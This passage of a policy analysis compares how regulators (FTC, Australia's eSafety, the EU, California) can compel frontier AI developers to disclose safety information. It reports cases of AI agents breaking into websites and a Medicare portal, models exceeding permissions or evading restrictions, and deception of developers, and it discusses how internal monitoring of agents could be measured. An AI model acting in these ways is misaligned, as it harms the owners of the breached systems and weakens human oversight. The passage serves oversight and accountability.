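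Companies answered FLI's question about emergencies in three ways that are hard to compare. Z.ai ticked all five measures on the list, including a live emergency drill in the past year and a tested way to withdraw a model within 12 hours. OpenAI wrote several paragraphs, and Anthropic again sent links. FLI credits Z.ai with "meaningful incident-response infrastructure", but ticking boxes takes little effort and FLI had no drill report to check.

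### What the FTC demanded

The FTC enforces American consumer protection and competition law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, especially for children. The orders went to Alphabet, Character.AI's developer, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (FTC, 2025). The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel answers for a study without a specific law enforcement purpose.

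The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* is much more demanding than any of the voluntary questionnaires. It has 23 items, defines 32 terms, and mostly covers the period since January 2022. A company had 45 days to respond, and an official who prepared or supervised the response had to swear to it. If the company could not answer a question fully, it had to provide what it had and explain what was missing and why. Within 14 days, it had to identify any requested information it did not hold and name whoever did.

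That last requirement would have helped eSafety with Chai, whose outside partner ran some of its safety checks. eSafety could have learned early which answers depended on the partner and sent the partner a notice too.

The FTC repeatedly told companies to "produce Documents sufficient to show" what they had described. Under this wording, a company does not have to hand over every relevant email, but it cannot rely on a description alone. The FTC also required all documents that the company had consulted to prepare its response, so FTC staff could compare the response with its sources.

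Several items cover gaps in eSafety's questions to the AI companion companies:

- For dependence, the FTC asked how many minutes people spent with a chatbot per day. It wanted the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles, broken down by age group. An average could hide a small number of children who talked to a chatbot for hours.
- For safeguards, it asked which measures a company had considered but not adopted, and why. A company that only has to list its safeguards can leave out the ones it rejected for hurting growth.
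- For releases, it asked for the thresholds a version had to meet and the job title of the person who approved it.

It is not known how well this worked. Hughes (2025), in *US FTC gets responses to chatbot survey as it prioritizes kids' privacy*, reported that the first responses were arriving in November 2025. In June 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, still described the resulting report as forthcoming (MLex, 2026), and the FTC is not known to have published any of the answers since. It has promised to present confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form. The public may therefore learn less about OpenAI from the FTC than it learned about Character.AI from eSafety, although the FTC itself may learn more than eSafety did.

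On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about security incidents and safeguards. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, attributes the details to an unnamed person familiar with the investigation, who also said the FTC planned to make executives testify. The investigation followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites. Unlike the chatbot study, it could lead to litigation.

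### What compulsion adds

Compulsion mainly gets more companies to reply. Every notice that eSafety gave before April 2026 eventually received some kind of reply, except the one to X about Grok. The voluntary exercises got replies from about half the companies: three of six for the OECD, five of nine for FLI and seven of 13 for the Transparency Index.

Compulsion works somewhat less well than this comparison suggests. Most of the companies that received eSafety's notices had many Australian users and so had a reason to cooperate. A fine from Australia or the US might not persuade DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download and run without dealing with the company. X's refusal also shows that a company with enough lawyers can delay a compulsory answer for years.

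Compulsion can also get a company to answer a question it would otherwise skip. Meta told eSafety how many safety staff it had in each category, but when FLI asked about AI safety researchers, Meta gave only the names of teams. The questions covered different kinds of work, though Meta could presumably have counted its researchers too. Google gave no figure to either eSafety or FLI.

A company can still answer a legal order vaguely, as Chai did when eSafety asked for its error rates. Some of the clearest answers, such as OpenAI's "After", were voluntary. Narrow questions with fixed options seem to produce clearer answers than the threat of punishment does.

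The threat of a penalty still helps when a company's first answer is poor. eSafety got a specific answer about red-teaming from Google only after asking a follow-up question. FLI could have asked Meta again for a headcount, but Meta would have been free to ignore the request.

Compulsion might also make some answers worse. OpenAI's lawyers may have been relaxed about admitting to a nonprofit that outside tests finished late, but they would probably examine every word of a sworn reply to a regulator that could sue the company. The voluntary surveys should therefore continue alongside any compulsory notice, and a regulator could compare the two sets of answers.

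### A specimen notice

The following ten questions are for a regulator with the power to ask about all of a developer's models, including unreleased ones. eSafety could ask only some of them under the current Expectations. The weak versions resemble questions that companies have answered easily without revealing much.

| Subject | Weak wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Do you test your models for dangerous capabilities? | For each model released in the period, list every test of whether it could help with a biological, chemical or cyber attack, or do AI research by itself. Give the date, the version tested, the score, and the score at which you would have added safeguards. |
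| Outside testing | Do independent experts test your models? | Name each outside tester. State what you paid it, how many days of access it had before release, which safeguards you switched off for it, and whether it could publish without your approval. |
| Skipped tests | Did you complete all appropriate tests before release? | List every test in your safety framework or test plan that you skipped, shortened or finished after release. Give the reason, and the job title of the person who approved it. |
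| Changes after testing | Did you test the model that you released? | Identify the version that went through the last full round of safety tests and the version you released. List all training in between. |
| Safety staff | Do you have a dedicated safety team? | On 30 June, how many full-time-equivalent staff worked mainly on each of these: dangerous-capability tests, research into controlling models, preventing misuse, and security? Count each person once. |
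| Computing power | Do you devote significant resources to safety research? | What percentage of the company's chip-hours went to safety research in each quarter? Leave out training that makes a product follow instructions or refuse requests. |
| Monitoring | Do you monitor AI agents inside the company? | What percentage of AI agents' sessions inside the company did your monitoring system read? List every system it did not cover. How many alerts did it raise, and how many did a person review? |
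| Internal use | Do you manage the risks of internal use? | For each model, including unreleased ones, on what date did the 100th employee gain access? Which safety tests had you finished by then? |
| Incidents | Have you had any serious safety incidents? | List every occasion when a model exceeded its permissions or got around a restriction in training, testing or use, whether or not anyone was harmed. Give the dates when it happened, when you found out, and when you told anyone outside the company. |
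| Security | Do you protect your models to a high standard? | On 30 June, how many people and automated accounts could copy the weights of your most capable model? When did you last hire outsiders to try to steal them, and did they succeed? |

A company could still try to avoid most of the strong questions. The next table gives a likely attempt for each and a record that would confirm an honest answer.

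| Subject | Likely evasive reply | Record that would confirm a true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | "We conduct extensive evaluations across all major risk areas." | Dated test logs and raw results |
| Outside testing | "We work with a diverse group of external experts." | Contracts, and the testers' original reports |
| Skipped tests | "We completed all testing appropriate to the level of risk." | The test plan as it stood before testing began, and the release approval |
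| Changes after testing | "We made only minor changes." | Training logs and digital fingerprints of both versions |
| Safety staff | "Safety is everyone's responsibility here." | Payroll records and an organisation chart for that date |
| Computing power | "We invest a substantial and growing share." | The usage logs of the company's computing clusters, sorted by project |
| Monitoring | "Our system covers all standard deployments." | A count of sessions in the access logs, set against the monitor's own count |
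| Internal use | "Appropriate safeguards apply to internal access." | The access list for each model, with the dates people joined it |
| Incidents | "No event met our threshold for a serious incident." | The incident tracker, including closed and downgraded entries |
| Security | "Our security is industry-leading." | The access list, and the report by the hired attackers |

Some of these replies resemble real ones. Google told FLI that it had worked with "a diverse group of external experts", though it named three of them. Apple gave eSafety much the same answer about its safety staff. OpenAI told FLI that its monitoring covered "all standard internal coding agent deployments", which does not show how many deployments were non-standard.

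The regulator could also copy the FTC's requirements that an official swear to the answers and explain any gaps. It should ban answers that consist only of links, because a company can edit a web page later. It should also require companies to write "none" or "not measured" instead of leaving a box empty, so that readers can tell a true zero from a missing figure.

Answering ten questions of this kind would still be a lot of work for a developer. Listing every time a model got around a restriction could produce thousands of trivial entries, since developers deliberately provoke such behaviour in tests. The regulator could ask for a total of the provoked cases and a full list of the others. The developer would then decide which cases were provoked, so the regulator should also inspect a random sample of the cases classed as provoked.

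### What each answer needs behind it

A written answer can settle the questions about outside testing and safety staff reasonably well, because people outside the company's management can contradict it. A tester knows how many days of access it had. If a developer claimed 300 people worked on safety when only 100 did, many of its employees would notice that the published figure was wrong. For any of the ten questions, a written admission of a gap is usually enough to settle the answer.

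Written answers are not enough for five of the subjects: skipped tests, changes after testing, computing power, internal use and incidents. Few outsiders know the facts about these, and an honest employee could easily misremember some of them. But the company should have records that it made at the time for its own purposes. A test plan written before the tests can reveal that a test is missing, whereas a list drawn up for the regulator afterwards will naturally match the tests the company ran.

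Documents can show that a company failed to report an incident it knew about, but not that it noticed every incident. To check for incidents the company missed, the regulator would need evidence from others, such as the owner of a website that a model broke into.

Dangerous capabilities, monitoring and security need testing. A score sheet can prove that a developer ran a test and that the model did badly, but not that the model would do badly for someone who tried harder to draw out the capability. The regulator, or an expert acting for it, would have to run its own tests with the safeguards switched off. This is practical, since OpenAI told FLI that it had given outside testers a version of its model without the training to refuse.

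An answer about monitoring needs to cover the system's detection rate as well as its coverage. A system that reads 95% of sessions and recognises 60% of the misbehaviour in them catches 57% of all misbehaviour, assuming misbehaviour is equally common in the unread sessions. The regulator can confirm the coverage from usage logs. To estimate the detection rate, it could plant examples of misbehaviour without telling the staff who handle the alerts. If the system caught all of 50 randomly chosen examples, the regulator could be about 95% confident that the system misses fewer than 6% of similar cases. Real misbehaviour might be subtler, so the examples would have to vary in difficulty.

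Similarly, an access list can show that 40 people are allowed to copy a model's weights, but only an attempted theft can show whether anyone else could. Written answers about security are especially weak because companies rarely publish details of how they protect their weights. For that reason, FLI does not grade this protection.

### Models that change and terms that stretch

Questions about a named model go out of date quickly. FLI's published questionnaire still listed GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the models to answer about. OpenAI and Google sensibly replied about newer models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a less cooperative company could have answered truthfully about a model that few people still used. FLI collected evidence until 3 June 2026 and assessed Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic released a more capable model, Fable 5, that month, before FLI published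 its grades in July.

The regulator can avoid this by defining the models by what happened to them, for example as every model that the company released during the reporting period or that more than 100 employees could use. The notice should require the company to list those models first, with the dates, and then answer every question for each. To keep the answers current between reports, the company could send a short update within two weeks of each new release. The update would cover only the questions about tests, changes and internal use, because headcounts change more slowly.

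Undefined terms cause as much trouble as old models. FLI defined broad internal deployment as a stage when "many teams" have access for normal use. One company might count five teams as many, while another might wait until half its staff had access. A threshold of 100 employees is arbitrary, but it is the same for every company. A company could stay below it by limiting access to 99 employees, so the regulator should also ask how many people had access on the day before release.

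"Safety research" is harder to define. Suppose a developer uses 100 million chip-hours in a quarter, including 2 million to test for dangerous capabilities and study how to control models, and 8 million to train its chatbot to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Its safety share is 2% by a narrow definition and 10% by a broad one. The specimen question uses the narrow definition because a company would do most of the chatbot training anyway to make its product useful. Some projects will still be hard to classify, so the company should name its ten largest and let readers judge.

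A regulator also has to allow for harms it did not foresee. The FTC did this by asking each company about its "Common Complaint Topics", which it defined as the ten subjects people complained about most, apart from technical faults and harms the company already tracked. The developers' notice could similarly ask for the ten most frequent causes of monitoring alerts.

### Secrets and dangerous details

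Companies will object that some answers contain trade secrets. The objection is strong for the total computing power a developer uses, which could help competitors estimate the size of its next model, so the specimen question requires only a percentage. The objection is weaker for staff numbers, since Meta, Snap and Discord allowed eSafety to publish theirs. A company might reasonably want to hide the name of an unreleased model, but it could write "Model A" in the published version and give the regulator the real name.

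The FTC aggregates companies' answers, which protects the companies but removes most of the value for the public. If the regulator announced that four developers had skipped a total of six tests, a customer could not tell which developer to avoid. The regulator should publish each company's answers with the company's name attached and withhold only the parts whose release would do specific harm.

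Some details could help attackers. A developer can safely disclose that it tested a model for biological weapons risks on a certain date and that the result triggered extra safeguards, but the prompts that got useful answers out of the model should stay secret. The names of people who can copy the weights should also stay secret, because criminals or foreign spies might try to bribe or threaten them. The number of such people is much less useful to an attacker, who would already assume that some exist. If hired testers found a way to steal the weights, the regulator could delay publishing the result until the company had fixed the problem, and set a deadline so that the company did not put off the repair.

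Outside experts would still need to see the withheld material, or nobody could judge whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI told FLI that it had already given the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, confidential information about the design of its safeguards. This let the institute test the safeguards more rigorously and find weaknesses more easily. OpenAI added that some government testers preferred not to publish their full findings.

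A regulator that collected such reports from every developer would become an attractive target for hackers. Its staff could read the most sensitive records, such as a report of a model's theft, at the developer's office and take away only their own conclusions.

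## Other legal powers that could obtain the information

A regulator that cannot learn enough from set questions can also make companies publish information on a schedule, report incidents soon after they happen, hand over documents, or open their systems to inspection and testing. Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act, which Parliament passed on 25 November 2026, redesigns eSafety's transparency notices and adds versions of some of these powers.

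### Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act

The Act makes online services responsible for keeping Australians safe from seriously harmful material and conduct. It applies to games, apps and AI chatbots, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026).

The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), a draft of 8 September, sets out the information powers in detail. Parliament later amended the bill, and some sections had new numbers by November, so the final Act may differ from the draft. The powers were still in the bill shortly before it passed. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) lists transparency measures, investigative powers, data access and "sock puppet identities" among the bill's main provisions.

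The new notices would replace the old ones, because the draft repeals Part 4 of the 2021 Act, including the Expectations. The codes and standards would also end, according to the law firm Mallesons' *Digital Duty of Care* (2026). Under the draft's timetable, these changes would take effect 12 months after the new Act receives royal assent, so no earlier than 25 November 2027. Until then, eSafety can keep sending notices under the old rules.

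| | Notices under the 2021 Act | Notices under the September draft |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How far a provider meets the Expectations | The safety of the service for Australians |
| Set questions | Allowed if eSafety ties them to the Expectations | Expressly allowed |
| Period that a report covers | 6 to 24 months | 6 to 24 months |
| Time to reply | At least 28 days | At least 28 days |
| What eSafety may publish | A summary | The full report or a summary |
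| Maximum penalty for a company | A$825,000 in April 2026 | About A$10.9 million |

The final amendments probably kept the six-month minimum between reports. Press reports on them describe higher fines and a right for users to sue, but mention no change to the reporting interval. If the minimum is still in place, eSafety cannot ask for monthly or quarterly reports, even from a developer that releases new models every few weeks.

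Section 192D of the draft would end the argument that X made over Grok by letting eSafety specify the questions a company must address. These could include how well the company's safety measures work, what resources it has, and how it performs against "specified standards, benchmarks or other metrics". eSafety could therefore choose a test, require every AI companion company to run it, and compare the scores. It could also ask about "emerging categories" of harm, which would cover children's dependence on chatbots.

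But a company would still have to comply only as far as it is "capable of doing so", so the draft keeps the old incentive not to measure things. Its rules on risk assessment weaken that incentive somewhat. Each provider must assess its risks in writing at least once a year, and again before any change that could add new ones. It must record how effective it expects its safeguards to be and why, and give the assessment to eSafety within 30 days of a request. A company that rated its filter's effectiveness "high" without ever testing it would have to record that the rating wasn't based on tests before anything went wrong.

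The draft would raise the maximum penalty for ignoring a notice to 6,000 penalty units, the units in which Australian law sets fines. Mallesons puts 60,000 units at about A$109 million, so 6,000 come to about A$10.9 million, roughly 13 times the maximum in April 2026. At the exchange rate that ABC News used, this is about US$7.2 million, or 12 hours of Twitter's 2021 revenue. The penalty that X agreed to equals 48 minutes of that revenue.

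A late amendment may have further raised the penalty for ignoring a notice. The Greens, a minor party whose Senate votes the government needed, secured an increase in the maximum penalty from A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue. But the A$109 million was the draft's penalty for breaching the duty of care itself, so a company that ignores a notice may still face only the smaller amount.

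The draft would slightly widen the range of subjects eSafety could ask about, because its list of seriously harmful material includes anything that "provides instruction for the commission of a criminal offence". eSafety could use this to ask whether a public chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, a question that fits awkwardly under the Expectations. It still mostly could not ask about the security of model weights or about models that only employees use, because a notice must concern the safety of an online service for Australians.

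The risk assessments must cover "all reasonably foreseeable risks". Mallesons asks what that phrase adds to the risks the duty already covers. UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, doubts that it adds much in practice, because the draft defines a safe online environment narrowly. UTS was thinking of risks to elections and media freedom, but the same reading would also leave out the risk of a model misbehaving during training.

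### Standing publication duties

Under section 192M of the draft, eSafety could order a class of services to publish the same information on their websites. Possible subjects include risk assessments, the number of moderators, the median time to resolve a complaint, and the number of complaints that nobody dealt with.

A publication duty would solve the problem of small samples. eSafety normally questions about four companies in a round, so a parent comparing ten chatbots finds answers for four at most. The duty would cover all ten, and the companies would publish their own figures without waiting months for eSafety to write a summary. The draft sets no minimum interval between publications, so eSafety could ask for quarterly figures, which it cannot do in a notice.

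California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, already imposes a duty of this kind on frontier AI developers. A developer with more than US$500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. These are roughly risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause US$1 billion in damage. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, including summaries of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

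SB 53 covers the use of AI models inside the company that developed them, which eSafety's notices mostly cannot. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this internal use, by default every three months. The public does not see these summaries, and they are less direct evidence than the assessments themselves, but an official at least learns that an unreleased model exists and that somebody has considered its risks.

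Publication duties give regulators much less flexibility than notices do. eSafety can tailor a notice to Chai's hosting arrangement or Discord's language filter, whereas a rule for a whole class has to suit companies that work very differently. Companies also learn to write text that satisfies a fixed list. Audits of platform reports in Europe found mismatched figures even under a common template, which suggests that someone needs to check what companies publish. The least burdensome arrangement would be to have companies publish a few standard figures continuously and to use notices for unusual ones.

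### Incident reporting

Notices and scheduled reports are of little use in an emergency because they describe a period that has already ended. If something goes wrong at the start of that period, the company might not have to mention it for several months.

Incident reporting starts the clock at the event, or more precisely when the company discovers it. Three laws apply this approach to frontier AI developers:

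| Law | Deadline | Recipient | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay"; a code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office | The duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | Since January 2026 |
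| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | State officials | From January 2027 |

Whether a firm must report an event depends on how the law defines an incident. SB 53 covers theft of model weights or loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a model broke into a company's website and copied a customer list, that would probably fall outside all of these categories. New York's law sets a shorter deadline but is also mainly about catastrophic harm.

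A wider definition would produce more reports, many of them trivial, and officials would need staff to sort them. A report written within 72 hours will also often be wrong about the cause. Neither problem justifies waiting until people have died. A company could first send three lines saying what happened, to whom, and whether it is still happening, then send a full account a month later.

The public may learn little even if the system works. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from 2027 its emergency office will publish only anonymised summaries once a year. This secrecy is reasonable while a security hole is unrepaired, but harder to defend a year later, when the company has fixed the problem and its customers still don't know which company was involved.

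### Document demands

eSafety took the AI companion companies' word for most of what they reported. A demand for documents lets a regulator compare the answer with records that the company made before it knew anyone would ask.

Under section 199 of the draft, eSafety could require anyone who can provide relevant information, not only the provider of a service, to produce documents, answer questions or attend an examination under oath. eSafety could therefore ask the partner that hosted Chai's model directly for its filter logs. Anyone who fails to comply commits an offence with a maximum penalty of 12 months in prison. The separate civil penalty is 1,000 penalty units, or about A$1.8 million for a company, which is lower than the penalty for ignoring a transparency notice.

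The European Commission has had a comparable power over developers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets it request the technical documentation that developers must keep, and any further information it needs to judge whether they comply. A developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also act on suggestions from a panel of independent scientists, which helps if its own staff don't know what to ask for.

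Private lawsuits are another way to get documents. *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the Australian Act gives people who suffer harm a right to sue. A court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant records. In *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026), the legal academics Tina Popa and Aashish Srivastava both expected this right to make companies more accountable. Most of the documents would stay within the case unless a party used them in open court. A claimant also has to suffer harm first and find the money to sue.

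Producing and reviewing documents takes the developer and the regulator far more work than written answers do. A large developer could produce hundreds of thousands of pages, and lawyers would argue over which were privileged. Asking for documents "sufficient to show" a stated fact, as the FTC did in its chatbot orders, limits this work. Employees who expect a regulator to read their messages may also write less down, which would be a loss in a safety team. There is no good solution to this, though a duty to write risk assessments at least guarantees that some record exists.

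The European power is also limited because the AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission can ask how a developer tested a model it sells in Europe, but has a weaker legal basis for asking about a research model that was never released.

### Inspection and testing

A regulator has to test a safeguard to know whether it works. Inman Grant called for independent technical scrutiny of platforms to address the lack of such testing, and the draft partly addresses it.

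The draft lets eSafety staff use accounts under false identities, regardless of a service's terms of use. They could pose as a 13-year-old on a companion app, mention self-harm, and record the reply. eSafety could also generate material with an AI service, unless producing or possessing the material is an offence. That restriction makes it hard to test filters for child abuse images, the subject the notices have dealt with most.

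Test accounts can catch a common failure with little effort but are poor at finding a rare one. If 300 randomly chosen test conversations produce no harmful reply, eSafety can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 conversations without a harmful reply. Two investigators with phones could not run that many. They would need an automated connection to the model, and the company could easily notice so much traffic and treat it differently.

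University researchers get similar permission to use false identities, and may get data from inside companies. The draft leaves the government to write separate rules on which data companies must hand over, to whom, and for what fee. Researchers must work for an Australian university, have approval from eSafety and an ethics committee, and not use the data for commercial benefit. A nonprofit such as METR, which has tested OpenAI's models, would not qualify. These conditions protect users' privacy, but they also make it unlikely that anyone will receive data on the Act's first day.

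The EU has the strongest power to test frontier AI. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the developer's response to an Article 91 information request is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. eSafety has no equivalent power to examine a model's internal workings.

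Britain already allows something close to inspection of online services, but not of AI development as such. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can make a company demonstrate its systems in real time, commission a report from an outside expert at the company's expense, and enter and inspect business premises. Separate powers to inspect AI companies have only been proposed. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models with the developers' agreement, so it depends on their goodwill.

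Testing needs specialists who are scarce and expensive, and it gives them access to very sensitive systems. It can also mislead, because a pass shows only that these testers did not find a way past the safeguards in the time they had. Reading the developer's own records first would help them use that time well.

### When each tool would have revealed the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

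For a rough comparison, suppose that the breach happened on 15 June, that OpenAI noticed it the same day, and that each tool was already in use:

| Tool | When officials would have learned of the breach | What would have had to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Half-yearly transparency report | Between 13 July 2026 and 11 January 2027 | eSafety had asked about break-ins |
| Quarterly publication, one month after the quarter | 31 July | The required list included break-ins |
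| Incident report within 15 days | 30 June | The definition covered a break-in without injuries |
| Incident report within 72 hours | 18 June | The same |
| Document demand | Probably not before September | Somebody already suspected a breach |
| Testing | Possibly a warning before June | Testers gave the agent a similar task and a realistic target |

The range for the transparency report is wide because of the six-month period. If the period had ended on the day of the breach, OpenAI would have had to report 28 days later. If it had begun that day, OpenAI could have waited almost seven months, by which time the government had already heard about the breach another way.

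Incident reporting would have been the fastest way to get the information. Quarterly publication would also have provided it before September, but only because the breach happened near the end of a quarter. Existing incident-reporting laws, however, might not have required a report. The breach seems to fall outside SB 53 unless the agent also deceived OpenAI in the way that law describes. New York's law was not yet in force. The EU's code of practice calls for serious cybersecurity breaches to be reported within five days, so the AI Office might have been told, depending on how serious the breach was and whether the agent ran on a model sold in Europe. None of these laws would have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

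The Digital Duty of Care Act would probably not have helped either. The draft covers material and conduct that encourages or gives instructions for a crime. An agent that breaks into a portal by itself does neither, and the people at risk may never have used an OpenAI product. Australia's privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of the personal information they hold, but that duty falls on the owner of the data, which cannot report a breach it has not noticed.

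A better rule would require a developer to notify both the regulator and the system's owner whenever its model enters another organisation's system without permission, regardless of the damage. The owner can fix the vulnerability and check what else happened, which no AI regulator can do for it. The rule should also cover unreleased models, since an intrusion is no less dangerous to the owner when the model is still in testing.

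This would still fail if the developer didn't notice the breach. If OpenAI had discovered it only in September, a 72-hour deadline would have started then, and only better monitoring inside the company could have helped.

Australia has also proposed an AI safety regulator. It could cover the subjects that eSafety cannot, but the Medicare case suggests that its powers would matter more than whether it exists. If the regulator had been able to question firms but firms had not been required to report incidents, it might have learned of the breach no earlier than the government did.

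### Objections to wider powers

American officials have complained most about the burden. David Brat, the US ambassador to Australia, said the law would impose "disproportionate compliance burdens on American companies relative to competitors", ABC News reported. *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety*, from the government's Office of Impact Analysis, lists responding to transparency notices as a cost, along with legal work and new internal systems.

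The communications minister, Anika Wells, replied that the law would not cover low-risk small businesses, such as a café with a website. The draft also requires eSafety to consider the burden of a notice before sending it. These protections are reasonable for small businesses like cafés, but the draft also lets the Minister excuse services that Australians use only "minimally", which could exempt risky AI companies. Chub AI, for example, had very few Australian users and no checks on its models' output. Exemptions should therefore depend more on risk than on size.

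For the largest developers, the burden is mostly duplication. OpenAI may soon have to describe the same safety tests in four formats for California, New York, the European Commission and eSafety. Regulators could cut most of this duplication by accepting each other's reports and asking only for what is missing.

The complaint about "regulatory fishing expeditions" comes from the Institute of Public Affairs' *Coercive new powers for eSafety to enforce u16 social media ban* (2026), in which the Australian think tank criticised an earlier bill on children's social media accounts. It also has some force against section 199, because eSafety can demand documents without suspecting a breach, as long as it has reason to believe that someone has information relevant to compliance. The draft lets people under examination bring an adviser and mostly stops courts from using their answers against them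 personally. It also gives companies a new right to challenge a transparency notice in the Administrative Review Tribunal, but adds no such right for document demands, which are more intrusive.

A regulator that can demand records only when it already suspects something will miss whatever a company has hidden well, so the power should partly be for finding problems nobody yet suspects. Tax authorities audit some people at random for that reason. A sensible compromise would let eSafety check a random sample of answers against documents without suspicion, but require it to name the fact it wants to confirm, and let the company appeal if the demand goes beyond what is needed to confirm it.

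Free speech critics have mostly objected to the duty of care. Brat predicted that vague definitions and large fines would "push platforms to censor lawful speech", and the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the bill "a blank check for political censorship". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, replied that the bill lets Australians choose what they see instead of "someone in the United States deciding" (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). That reply works for recommendation feeds, but it doesn't address the worry, which Mallesons shares, that platforms will remove lawful speech.

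Requiring companies to answer questions threatens speech less than fining them for harmful content, but it can still harm speech. In 2024 a US appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. X had argued that the state was forcing it to speak on contested political subjects. A company that must explain every quarter why it left certain posts up may well start removing them. Asking how many people can copy a model's weights creates no such pressure, so this objection is much weaker against most of the information a frontier AI regulator would want.

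Johnson and Ambrose (2026), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, warn in *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications* that unchecked enforcement power threatens encryption. This concern also applies more to the duty of care than to the notices. eSafety could order a company that breached the duty to take specified action, and the company might find it hard to comply without reading private messages. A company answering a notice can tell eSafety which messages it cannot scan without weakening its encryption.

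The draft would let eSafety publish a company's full report instead of relying on summaries, but eSafety must leave out anything whose release could lead someone to sue for breach of confidence. Under its current guidance, eSafety weighs such harm against the public interest. The draft has no such test, so a company might keep an embarrassing fact about a supplier secret by signing a confidentiality agreement with that supplier. California's rule for published frameworks is better. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years.

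Enforcing any of this against foreign companies remains difficult. The draft lets eSafety require a provider to name a contact person living in Australia, and eSafety can then serve notices on the company through that person. This should prevent arguments like Telegram's that eSafety had not properly given it the notice. But it does not help eSafety collect money from a company with no Australian assets, or stop a company from leaving the Australian market, as Chub AI did. The EU has more leverage because few developers would abandon a market of 450 million people to avoid an evaluation. California has even more because several of the leading developers are based there.

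The new Australian powers may also be short-lived. Taylor has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election. If the first six-month reporting period began on 25 November 2027, the first reports would be due in late June 2028 at the earliest, and the second just before Christmas. eSafety might therefore receive only one round of regular reports before the election, which would not be enough to show whether any company had improved.
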